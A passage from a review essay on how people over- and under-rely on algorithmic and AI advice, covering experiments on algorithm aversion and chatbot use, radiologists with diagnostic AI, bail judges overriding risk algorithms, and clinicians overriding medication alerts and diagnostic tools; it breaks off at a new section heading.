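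Seeing errors doesn't always put people off. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people continued to prefer an expert system's advice after seeing it err. People may also be put off without seeing the errors themselves. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, participants read the model's average error but didn't watch it perform, and only 47% chose it unaltered for the airline task. Comparing that with the 66% is risky, because one experiment involved 20 forecasts and the other just one. Still, the comparison suggests that disclosing an algorithm's error rate could discourage some people from using it.

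People are also more willing to choose an algorithm over someone else's judgement than over their own. In the airline task, 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant, 22 percentage points more than chose it over themselves, though confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both cases. So part of the apparent distrust of algorithms is attachment to one's own opinion, which also leads people to discount advice from other humans. Consistent with this, when Dietvorst and colleagues paid for any forecast within 20 percentiles instead of 5 in the 2015 studies, fewer people bet on the model. Participants' confidence in the model hadn't changed, but the easier target had made them more confident in themselves.

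Whether people prefer advice from a human or an algorithm may depend less on the kind of task than on who the human is. Logg and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people preferred their friends' recommendations for books, films and jokes to a computer's, and more often followed a doctor's recommendation for an operation than a computer's. But Logg and colleagues' own participants preferred the algorithm even for romantic attraction, which counts against the idea that people want algorithms for arithmetic and humans for matters of taste or health. A simpler explanation is that the human adviser in the earlier studies was a friend or a doctor, who may well know something useful, whereas in Logg and colleagues' experiments it was a group of strangers with no special knowledge.

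People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still rely on it too little, so under-reliance doesn't require an aversion to machines. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues gave 671 people advice and told them it was either one randomly chosen person's estimate or an algorithm's estimate based on 314 people. To be as accurate as possible, someone should move about halfway towards a single stranger's guess and almost all the way towards the average of 314. People moved 24% of the way towards the stranger's estimate and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's, so they fell further short of the ideal with the algorithm.

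### Does aversion survive chatbots?

Those experiments mostly used simple formulas that few participants had seen before. Many people now use chatbots regularly, and in several recent experiments participants accepted AI output too readily.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review an incorrect mark of 5 out of 10 for a piece of student work. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out that the work deserved either 8 or 2. Some teachers were told that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had. When the work deserved 8, the teachers' own marks were off by an average of 1.4 points if they were told the mark came from a colleague and 1.6 if they were told it came from an AI. After adjusting for teachers' characteristics, the researchers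 estimated that the AI label increased the error by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the work deserved 2, the label made no significant difference.

Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect on harsh marks to teachers' belief in the AI's ability. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague, whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient. The teachers also said they were, on average, somewhat unwilling to let AI grade students and had ethical doubts about it. So people can dislike letting an algorithm make a decision and still correct its mistakes less than a colleague's. Every mark in the experiment was wrong, so it can't show how often teachers would reject a correct one.

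In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) showed 295 people 80 faces, half of them real and half computer-generated, with guidance on which was which. The guidance was correct for 40 of the faces and wrong for the other 40. People rejected correct guidance on 9.5 of 40 faces when it supposedly came from an AI and on 9.8 when it supposedly came from humans, so there was no sign of aversion to the AI.

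Pearson and colleagues also conclude that people used the guidance strategically, because they agreed with it more often when it was right, but people who ignored the guidance would show the same pattern. Their comparison group, from an earlier study, judged 67% of faces correctly without guidance. At that accuracy, someone who never looked at the guidance would agree with about 27 of the 40 correct suggestions and 13 of the 40 wrong ones. People who had the AI guidance agreed with 30.5 correct suggestions and 17.9 wrong ones on average. The guidance seems to have swayed them about as much when it was wrong as when it was right, and their overall accuracy was no better than the comparison group's.

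In both experiments, participants saw the supposed AI output whether or not they wanted it. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Steven Shaw of the Wharton School argues that this differs from letting people decide when and how to consult a live assistant.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran experiments with 1,372 people, using questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the correct answer on some questions and the tempting one on others.

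In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did, they adopted its answer 93% of the time if it was correct and 80% of the time if it was wrong. People with no chatbot got 46% of the questions right. Those with access got 71% right when the researchers set it to answer correctly and 32% when they set it to answer incorrectly. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny. The 80% figure probably overstates the surrender, since many people would have given the chatbot's wrong answers anyway.

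The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes another 2026 experiment, in which the researchers deliberately chose a model that was usually wrong on their questions. People working alone answered 27% of the questions correctly, compared with 9% for people with the AI. Paying people with the AI for accuracy raised their score only to 16%.

None of this directly contradicts Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants turned against the model after seeing how its forecasts turned out. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants weren't told whether the chatbot had been right. Their third experiment is a closer test because half of the participants learned after every question whether they had been right, so they could notice when the chatbot had misled them. This group also earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer.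 If seeing errors made people lose confidence in the chatbot generally, this group should have rejected more of its correct answers.

| | Rejected correct answers | Rejected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 12% | 20% |
| Payment and feedback | 8% | 42% |

They rejected fewer, and their discrimination (d′, a signal detection measure) was about 1.2, compared with 0.3 in the other group. This may be mostly because they worked harder, since the payment and feedback also raised accuracy on a question without the chatbot from 42% to 64%. The table covers only questions on which people consulted the chatbot, so anyone who lost faith in it and stopped asking would drop out of these figures.

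People can still reject a chatbot's correct answers fairly often. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, participants did so on 20% of the questions where they had consulted it. When they had only 30 seconds per question, the figure was 33%, though some may have run out of time.

But people missed more correct answers by not asking for them than by rejecting them. In the first experiment, people got 29% of the questions wrong when the chatbot was set to be correct. Rejecting its answer can account for at most 4 of those percentage points, and the rest came from questions on which they hadn't opened the chat. They didn't necessarily lose much overall by leaving it closed, since the chatbot would have been wrong about half of the time. With a reliable assistant, they would lose far more.

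## Trusting one's own judgement too much

People also turn down correct advice when they have nothing against the adviser, because they give their own opinion too much weight. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting, and they studied it in advice between people long before AI advice was common. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) measured it in three studies in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*. They also found that advisers acquired reputations quickly and seemed to lose a good one more easily than they gained it. Dietvorst and colleagues later found a similar pattern with algorithms.

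### What discounting costs

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 37% of the way towards advice when nothing suggested that the adviser was especially good or bad, 32% when the adviser's description suggested a poor adviser, and 48% when it suggested a good one.

Moving 37% of the way towards an equally accurate adviser's estimate, instead of halfway, does little harm. Suppose two people each have a typical error of 10, and their errors are unrelated. If one of them moves halfway towards the other's estimate, her typical error falls to 7.1. If she moves only 37% of the way, it falls to 7.3.

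Discounting advice adds much more error when the adviser is better. If the adviser's typical error is 5, she should move 80% of the way toward the advice, which would give her a typical error of 4.5. If she moves only 48% of the way, her typical error is 5.7, which is worse than the 5 she would get by copying the advice. So people can give better advisers more weight and still lose the most accuracy by discounting the best ones.

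Overweighting one's own judgement also does more harm as the number of advisers grows. *Exploiting the wisdom of others to make better decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012) cites earlier findings that people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. With eight independent advisers who are each as accurate as she is, a person should give her own opinion only a ninth of the weight.

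### Why people prefer their own answer

One explanation is that people know their own reasons but not the adviser's. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel asked people questions such as how many calories an orange contains. Someone who guesses 60 knows how she got there, but not how an adviser got 80. A planner who adjusts a statistical sales forecast is in a similar position, since she knows about next week's promotion but can't see which patterns in the data the forecast reflects. But her reasons deserve extra weight only if they make her more accurate than the adviser, and remembering them is no evidence that they do.

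If this explanation is right, showing people the adviser's reasons should make them discount its advice less. That may be part of why explanations with examples made people switch to correct advice more often in the experiment on explanation styles.

*Receiving other people's advice* (Yaniv, 2004) found that more knowledgeable people discounted advice more, which is reasonable unless the adviser is also more knowledgeable. It also found that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their own estimate. A very different answer may mean that the adviser misread the question, but it may equally mean that the person did, and then she discounts the advice she most needs.

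People may also reject correct AI advice because they overrate their own judgement. One fact-checking study attributes such rejections to participants' overconfidence in themselves rather than distrust of the AI.

*Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, defends discounting advice as a sensible habit. People in advice experiments would earn more if they took more advice, but outside the experiments, trusting others too much can end very badly. This seems a plausible explanation of where the habit comes from. But a hospital whose AI has no motive to deceive anyone still loses correct advice when its staff discount what the AI tells them.

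### Knowing that the adviser is better

Most of these explanations imply that people would use advice well if they knew how good it was. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 89 people. Participants watched a cloud of dots for half a second, estimated the direction in which some of them were moving together, and said how likely their estimate was to be right. They then saw an artificial adviser's estimate and confidence, gave a final answer and learned the correct one.

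Each participant spent 54 rounds with each of seven advisers, which the researchers had built from that participant's own performance. One adviser matched the participant in every respect. Two differed in accuracy, one 20 percentage points higher than the participant and the other 20 points lower. Another two differed in average confidence, one higher and the other lower. The last two were as accurate and as confident as the participant, but one was reliably more confident when it was right, while the other's confidence was unrelated to whether it was right.

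The advisers were about as accurate as the participants overall, so the average weight on advice should have been about 0.5. It was 0.36, close to the figure for ordinary human advisers in Bailey and colleagues' data. That is some evidence against explaining the discount by suspicion of an adviser's motives, since participants knew that these advisers were artificial. (A lifelong habit of suspicion might not switch off so easily, of course.)

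The shortfall was largest with the more accurate adviser. Its advice raised participants' accuracy by 16 percentage points, but they remained 6 points below the adviser and 12 points below a statistical model that made the best use of everything they had seen. The model was about 6 points more accurate than the adviser, so the participants' own estimates were worth including. But participants gave their own estimates so much weight that they would have been more accurate if they had copied the adviser.

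Participants didn't think they were generally better than their advisers. They estimated that they had been right 55% of the time and the advisers 56%, when the true figures were 46% and 45%. They could also tell that the more accurate adviser was better than they were, although they put the gap at about 10 percentage points instead of 20.

In a second experiment, with 43 of the 89 people, the researchers showed participants both track records before each set of rounds. The average weight on advice was 0.35. Overall, these participants came no closer to the ideal than those who had to work out the track records themselves. With the more accurate adviser, they still ended 4 points below the ideal.

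Zonca and colleagues conclude that people make two mistakes. They start by overrating their own answer, and they fail to apply what they know about an adviser in general to the case at hand. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) compares the second mistake to thinking an adviser knows more than you on average, but not this time.

People seem to make the same mistake about themselves, judging their overall record more realistically than any single answer. In the first experiment, participants' confidence averaged 69% as they answered, yet they later estimated that they had been right only 55% of the time. More overconfident participants also discounted advice more, though this correlation doesn't show that overconfidence was the cause.

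Participants also misread the advisers' confidence. They gave more weight to advisers who were confident on average, even when those advisers were no more accurate, but responded too little when an adviser was more confident than usual. This is worrying when AI systems state everything with equal assurance, because people may trust them because of their tone and miss the occasional useful signal.

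### Radiologists with an AI

The moving-dots task required no training, and participants had no information that the advisers lacked. Agarwal and colleagues instead studied professionals who had relevant information of their own. They recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers, and gave them chest X-rays of 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and estimated the probability of each condition from the image alone.

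Radiologists read X-rays with four sets of information: the image alone, the image plus the AI's probabilities, the image plus the patient's clinical history, and the image plus both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For each medical condition they considered, they moved a slider to show how likely it was and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

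The researchers used three designs:

| Radiologists | What each one read |
|---|---|
| 159 | 60 patients once each, 15 under each condition |
| 33 | 60 patients four times each, once under each condition, at least two weeks apart |
| 35 | 50 patients without the AI, then the same 50 with it |

The first design is simple, but it never shows how the AI changed a radiologist's opinion of a particular patient. The other two do.

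Before starting, the radiologists read about the AI's accuracy, saw its output for 50 example patients and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. In a survey afterwards, only 16% described the AI as inaccurate. General distrust of the AI is therefore unlikely to explain much of what they did.

The main analysis covers two broad conditions, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition would receive a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Combining the AI's probability with a radiologist's in a statistical formula raised the score to 0.88, so each probability contained information the other lacked.

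Radiologists who saw the AI's probabilities moved their own closer to them, reducing the average gap by 18%, but their accuracy didn't improve on average. Clinical history, by contrast, brought their probabilities 4% closer to the expert panel's verdicts.

The average combines gains and losses. Seeing the AI's output made radiologists more accurate when the AI gave a condition a low probability, but less accurate when it gave an intermediate one. The output also improved the accuracy of radiologists who were uncertain on their own and reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that a condition was absent. Overall, 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI.

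When the AI ruled out a condition with high confidence, it was more accurate alone than radiologists who had seen its output. The radiologists adjusted their assessments in the right direction, but not far enough. When the AI's prediction was uncertain, radiologists working alone were more accurate than the AI.

The 78% figure depends on who decides the correct diagnosis. When Agarwal and colleagues judged each radiologist against the average of the other participants instead of the expert panel, the AI beat only 43% of them if those others had seen the clinical history, and 48% if they hadn't. A standard set by other participants probably favours radiologists who share their habits. Still, the AI's advantage over a typical participant is less certain than the 78% figure suggests. The pattern of gains and losses remained under the alternative standards, and it is more informative than that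 figure.

### The log-odds model

The extra information shouldn't have made anyone worse, because an ideal reasoner ignores what is useless and uses the rest, so on average she can't do worse by seeing the AI's output. The radiologists must have been combining the evidence badly, and Agarwal and colleagues built a model to find out how.

The model starts from Bayes' rule. As in the earlier example of automation neglect, a radiologist should multiply her own odds by a factor, the AI's likelihood ratio, which has to allow for what she already knows. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

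log(final odds) = log(AI's likelihood ratio) + log(own odds)

To allow for mistakes, the researchers put a weight on each term:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds)

An ideal reasoner has b = d = 1. Automation neglect means b is smaller than d, and the researchers call the reverse automation bias.

They estimated the weights from the two designs in which the same radiologist read the same patient with and without the AI. In the best-fitting version of the model, radiologists used about a quarter of the AI's evidence (b = 0.26) and most of their own (d = 0.88).

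Suppose a radiologist thinks a disease has a 20% chance of being present, or odds of 0.25. Suppose also that the AI's output is nine times as likely if the disease is present as if it is absent, and, for now, that its evidence is independent of hers.

| | Own odds after weighting | AI's factor after weighting | Final odds | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner | 0.25 | 9 | 2.25 | 69% |
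| Estimated weights | 0.25^0.88 = 0.30 | 9^0.26 = 1.77 | 0.52 | 34% |

She ends up at half the probability that the evidence supports. The AI's evidence would have to multiply the odds by 4 to move an ideal reasoner from 20% to 50%, but by about 109 to move someone with the estimated weights that far.

Judging by the radiologists' decisions, the median radiologist considered a false alarm half as bad as a missed disease, so a follow-up is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above 33%. At 34%, the radiologist in the example would only just order one.

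### Counting the same evidence twice

Neglect explains why the radiologists gained too little from the AI, but not why they sometimes got worse. To explain that, the model has to include a second mistake: the radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

Suppose 15% of patients have a disease. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 30% probability of disease, just below her 33% threshold. The AI reports 35%. If she knew nothing about the patient, that report would be evidence of disease, since it roughly triples the odds implied by the 15% base rate.

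But she already knows about the shadow. Suppose that when patients with a shadow like this have the disease, the AI usually reports a higher figure, such as 60%. Its 35% is then mildly reassuring. If it should lower the odds she gives the disease by a fifth, she should end at 26% and leave the patient alone.

If she treats the AI's output as fresh evidence, she raises her estimate instead. With the estimated weights, she ends at 39% and orders a needless follow-up. The same happened in the experiment: AI probabilities between 20% and 60% raised radiologists' estimates on average, although an ideal reasoner would have lowered the estimate.

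Underweighting the AI could not have produced this by itself. Suppose a radiologist gives her own evidence full weight (d = 1) and correctly allows for the overlap, but gives the AI's evidence only a quarter of its proper weight. She would dismiss a finding on her own, but with the AI's evidence she crosses her threshold and orders a follow-up. That evidence must have pointed towards disease, so an ideal reasoner, who would give it full weight, would have moved further in the same direction and also crossed the threshold.

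The same argument works in reverse for findings she drops. The ideal reasoner would also change every decision she changes. She misses some improvements, but on the available evidence she never makes a decision worse. If she misjudges the overlap, this is no longer guaranteed, because she may move in the wrong direction or too far in the right one.

Strictly, the guarantee requires d to be exactly 1. At the estimated value of 0.88, a radiologist at 32% would move to 34% after seeing an uninformative AI output, crossing the 33% threshold. Giving the AI too much weight could also do harm, but these radiologists gave it too little. Misjudging the overlap accounts for the losses in the experiment.

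Agarwal and colleagues checked this by sorting readings according to what the second mistake should do to them:

| Effect of treating the AI's evidence as independent | Share of readings | Change in error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, without overstating what the AI adds | 25% | 9.5 points lower |
| Right direction, but overstating what the AI adds | 52% | 3.2 points higher |
| Wrong direction | 22% | 4.2 points higher |

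Error here is the gap, in percentage points, between the radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict. The three changes nearly cancel out when weighted by their shares, which is why the AI made no difference on average.

The exact weights are less certain than the pattern. In a version of the model that assumes radiologists correctly accounted for overlap, b is 0.53 and d is 1.02, but that version fits the data much worse. The researchers also leave open whether radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of how the AI works. Both explanations would produce the same numbers, but a clearer description of the AI would help only in the second case.

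Telling these radiologists to trust the AI more could make their estimates less accurate. If the radiologist who saw the shadow gave the AI's evidence its full weight and still ignored the overlap, she would end at 59% instead of 39%, even further from the correct 26%. She needs to know what the AI adds to her own reading, and she can't work that out from a probability alone.

### Which radiologists benefit

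Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data to see whether people who judge their own accuracy well benefit more from AI. Most of the 15 conditions in the analysis are rare, so agreement with the expert panel was already high without the AI, at 90.09%. With the AI, it rose to 90.61%.

Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more from AI advice. Being one standard deviation closer went with an extra gain of about half a percentage point, roughly as large as the average gain. Less accurate radiologists also gained more, as one might expect, since they had more errors to correct.

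This fits Zonca and colleagues' results, but it isn't strong evidence that overconfidence was the problem. Martin's measure treats underconfidence and overconfidence as equally bad. When Martin used a measure that distinguished them, more confident radiologists still appeared to gain less, but the association was weak enough to be due to chance.

The experiment can't show whether radiologists would change after months with the same AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) tracked nearly 400 radiologists and over 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged. By the second year, they rejected 12%, although some still rejected about half. They may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have stopped questioning its findings.

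### Judges and hiring managers who overrule algorithms

Outside experiments, overseers often override algorithms because they believe they know something the algorithm doesn't. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reports a 2018 finding by Hoffman, Kahn and Li that managers who overrode hiring recommendations more often ended up with worse employees. This suggests that managers overrode too freely, but it doesn't show what share of them did better than the algorithm.

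Angelova and colleagues estimated that share for bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. An algorithm there predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offence if released before trial, and recommends release or detention. The judge makes the final decision. By law, judges may consider only the risk of such misconduct, so they can't easily justify an override by citing another goal.

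The researchers compared each judge's misconduct rate with the algorithm's at the same release rate, because a judge who releases hardly anyone will see little misconduct. For a judge who released 80 of 100 defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores.

Some of those 80 would be people whom the judge had detained, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. But the court assigned defendants to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate misconduct in the whole group by comparing strict and lenient judges. Lenient judges release nearly everyone with a low risk score, so their cases show how most of that group behaves. The researchers then extended the trend from strict to lenient judges to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone.

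Overrides made outcomes worse on average. At the same release rates, judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15%. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The 90% and 10% are shares of judges, not of overrides. Judges in the 90% may have made many good overrides that their bad ones outweighed, and those in the 10% will also have made some bad ones. The results also combine two kinds of override: releasing people the algorithm would detain and detaining people it would release.

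The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. To test this, the researchers trained a second algorithm to predict each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone. The better judges' actual decisions were better than the predicted ones, so whatever else they noticed was useful. The worse judges' decisions were worse than the predicted ones, so they would have done better by sticking to their usual response to the recorded facts.

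The worse judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey about setting money bail, they put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more on mental health, drug use and financial resources.

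Some judges evidently override recommendations partly because of who is watching, and not only because they trust their own predictions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed.

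A court that wanted to let only the better judges override the advice would struggle to identify them in advance. The better judges were similar to the others in demographics, politics and years of experience, and they included both strict and lenient judges. The one notable difference was that far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

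## Clinical decision support: when clinicians overrule correct advice

In the bail study, researchers could estimate whether a judge's overrides did more harm than good overall, but could not tell which ones were mistakes. In medicine, reviewers can assess a single override by checking the patient's notes. They have often done this for medication alerts, which run on simple rules.

### Medication alerts

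When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software checks the order against its rules. It may warn her that the drug interacts with another one the patient takes, or that the dose is too high for someone with weak kidneys. She can change the order or override the warning.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found average override rates between 46% and 96%. Depending on the study, reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. In every study, at least 63% of allergy alert overrides were appropriate, compared with at most 57% of overrides of alerts about prescribing for elderly patients.

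An override rate is therefore weak evidence of under-reliance until someone checks whether the overrides were justified. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined overrides of drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, and *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined overrides of alerts about drugs and kidney function.

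| | Drug interactions | Kidney function |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 24,849 | 4,120 |
| Share that prescribers overrode | 60% | 78% |
| Sampled overrides that reviewers judged appropriate | 338 of 496 (68%) | 85 of 289 (29%) |
| Implied share of correct alerts that prescribers overrode | 32% | 72% |

The last row is a rough calculation based on the assumptions that every accepted alert was correct and that the sampled overrides were typical. The overrides probably weren't typical, because the drug-interaction sample came entirely from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and the kidney sample came from only 35 prescribers. Still, the inappropriate overrides of interaction alerts put patients at higher risk of sudden falls in blood pressure, heart damage and serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal drug reaction.

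Doctors override many alerts partly because so many are useless. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts for 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, and only 28, about one in 14, were clinically relevant. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre whose system averaged 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts.

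Repeated false alarms can lead to alert fatigue. At first, a doctor reads each alert and dismisses most of them after a moment's thought. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding can become a habit over time, and the doctor then dismisses real warnings too. A doctor who needs more convincing because most alerts are false has sensibly raised her threshold for accepting them, but one who has stopped reading them can't tell good alerts from bad.

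The evidence that a high volume of alerts causes this is only suggestive. In the kidney study, the 40 prescribers who each triggered more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% for the others. Similarly, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that nurses in UK hospitals who received more than 20 alerts per shift said they were less vigilant than those who received fewer than 10, and they also overrode more alerts. But people who see many alerts may differ in other ways. A doctor who treats kidney patients all day, for example, will trigger more kidney alerts and may have better reasons to override them.

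Doctors sometimes override an alert to put off a decision rather than to reject the advice, which is lost only if they never come back to it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* studied an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times, and in 650 of those cases they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient.

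Other overrides may reflect something the doctor knows about the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings that a patient's genes make certain painkillers riskier. Judging from its figures, doctors overrode 60% of the warnings when the patient had used such a painkiller before, and only 4% when the patient hadn't. Presumably many of the previous users had tolerated the drug. But renewing old prescriptions out of habit would produce the same pattern.

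### Specialists who overruled a correct diagnosis

Researchers can count rejected correct advice more directly when an AI diagnoses images whose correct diagnosis is already known. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, tested 13 doctors at a hospital in Seoul: three professors of ear medicine, five senior residents and five junior residents. The doctors diagnosed 100 images of eardrums, then diagnosed the same images three months later with an AI's answers visible. For the main question, they chose among chronic otitis media (here, a perforated eardrum), fluid behind the eardrum, and neither. The AI was right on 95 of the 100 images.

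The AI's answer contradicted the doctor's first diagnosis in 499 of the 1,300 readings. The doctors adopted its answer in 395 of these cases and rejected it in the other 104. Only 33 of those 104 final diagnoses were right.

The AI was not necessarily right in the other 71 cases, because with three possible answers both the AI and the doctor could be wrong. But the published figures limit how often this could have happened. The AI misdiagnosed five images, so the 13 doctors saw wrong advice in 65 readings. In 16 of those, they switched from their first diagnosis to the AI's, and in 33 they rejected the AI's answer and were right. That leaves 16 readings in which both could have been wrong. The doctors therefore rejected correct advice between 55 and 71 times, or 13–16% of the times that correct advice contradicted them.

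The same calculation for each group gives the fifth row of this table:

| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis right | 79% | 65% | 54% |
| Disagreements with the AI | 76 | 187 | 236 |
| Rejected the AI's answer | 26 (34%) | 30 (16%) | 48 (20%) |
| Right after rejecting it | 11 of 26 (42%) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 8 of 48 (17%) |
| Correct advice rejected, when it contradicted them | 21–24% | 6–10% | 15–18% |
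| Final diagnosis right | 90% | 94% | 87% |

The professors began well ahead of the senior residents but finished behind them. The professors had the most reason to trust their own judgment, but even they were wrong more often than right when they rejected the AI's advice. The junior residents rejected less of the advice than the professors did, but were much worse at choosing which advice to reject.

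The comparison is weak because it includes only three professors. Some of the rejections may also have been accidental. In 33 other readings, doctors who had first given the correct diagnosis gave a wrong one three months later, even though the AI showed them the correct one. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the normal variation in a doctor's readings over time. The doctors spent a median of three seconds on each image, so they can't have weighed every disagreement carefully.

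A study of Barrett's oesophagus found more resistance to AI advice. In this condition, the lining of the gullet changes and can develop into cancer. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, analysed how 22 endoscopists, four of them experts, judged 96 videos with and without an AI that highlighted suspicious areas. They report that examiners disregarded correct advice in 16% of cases. That figure includes cases in which the AI was wrong, so it understates how often examiners rejected correct advice:

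| Cases counted | Wrong despite correct advice | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 165 of 1,034 | 16% |
| Decisions with correct advice | 165 of 880 | 19% |
| Decisions where the examiner started wrong and the advice was correct | 154 of 240 | 64% |

When the advice could have corrected a mistake, examiners kept their wrong answer almost two thirds of the time.

Roser and colleagues suggest that blindly trusting the AI would have led to about 16% more correct assessments. But the examiners would also have lost 55 correct assessments, in cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. The net gain would have been 110 cases, raising accuracy from 74% to 85%.

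The researchers suggest algorithm aversion as an explanation, particularly for the experts, who kept their wrong answer in 41 of 57 cases (72%), compared with 113 of 183 (62%) for the other examiners. But the study didn't test how examiners would respond to the same advice from a colleague, so they may simply have been attached to their own answers. The examiners also rated the AI's predictions as fairly trustworthy. In interviews, they often couldn't name a specific reason for disregarding the AI, and said that it "did not feel right".

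### Doctors with a chatbot: not asking and not believing

The doctors in these two studies saw the AI's output whether they wanted it or not. With a chatbot, they first have to ask.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half of the doctors could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

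The trial doesn't show that the doctors saw the right answers and rejected them. The researchers used a refined prompt when testing GPT-4 on its own, while the doctors wrote their own prompts and may have seen different answers. The scoring also gave credit for listing evidence for and against three possible diagnoses. A model can write out this evidence in seconds, but a doctor with about ten minutes per case might reasonably omit some of it. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* points out that the trial did not identify overconfidence as the cause.

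Healy and colleagues repeated the comparison with 22 UK doctors and examined what the doctors asked the model. The doctors scored 66.3% without the model and 73.7% with it. The higher score was still 21.3 percentage points below the model's score alone, which was therefore about 95%. The doctors asked it about only 30% of the questions.

If a doctor copied the model's answer to 30% of the questions and scored her usual 66.3% on the rest, she would average 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 66.3, or about 75%. The doctors actually scored 73.7%, so not asking the model could explain nearly the whole gap between their score and its 95%. This rough calculation assumes that they asked about questions of average difficulty. If they asked about the hardest ones, copying the model's answers would have helped them more, and rejected advice must account for more of the gap.

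These trials used models that are now far out of date, and later results are more encouraging. *Calibrated Reliance* describes a trial in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in five written cases. Using GPT-4 raised the doctors' scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, showed doctors AI advice without their having to ask for it. The 46 dermatology doctors, from 21 countries, each answered 16 questions. After each answer, they saw a response with citations from a language-model system called CORA and could change their answer. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. But in 61 of the 171 cases (36%) where the doctor was initially wrong and CORA was right, the doctor did not adopt CORA's answer. Disbelief therefore remains a substantial problem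 even when every doctor sees the advice.

### Red alerts in Nairobi

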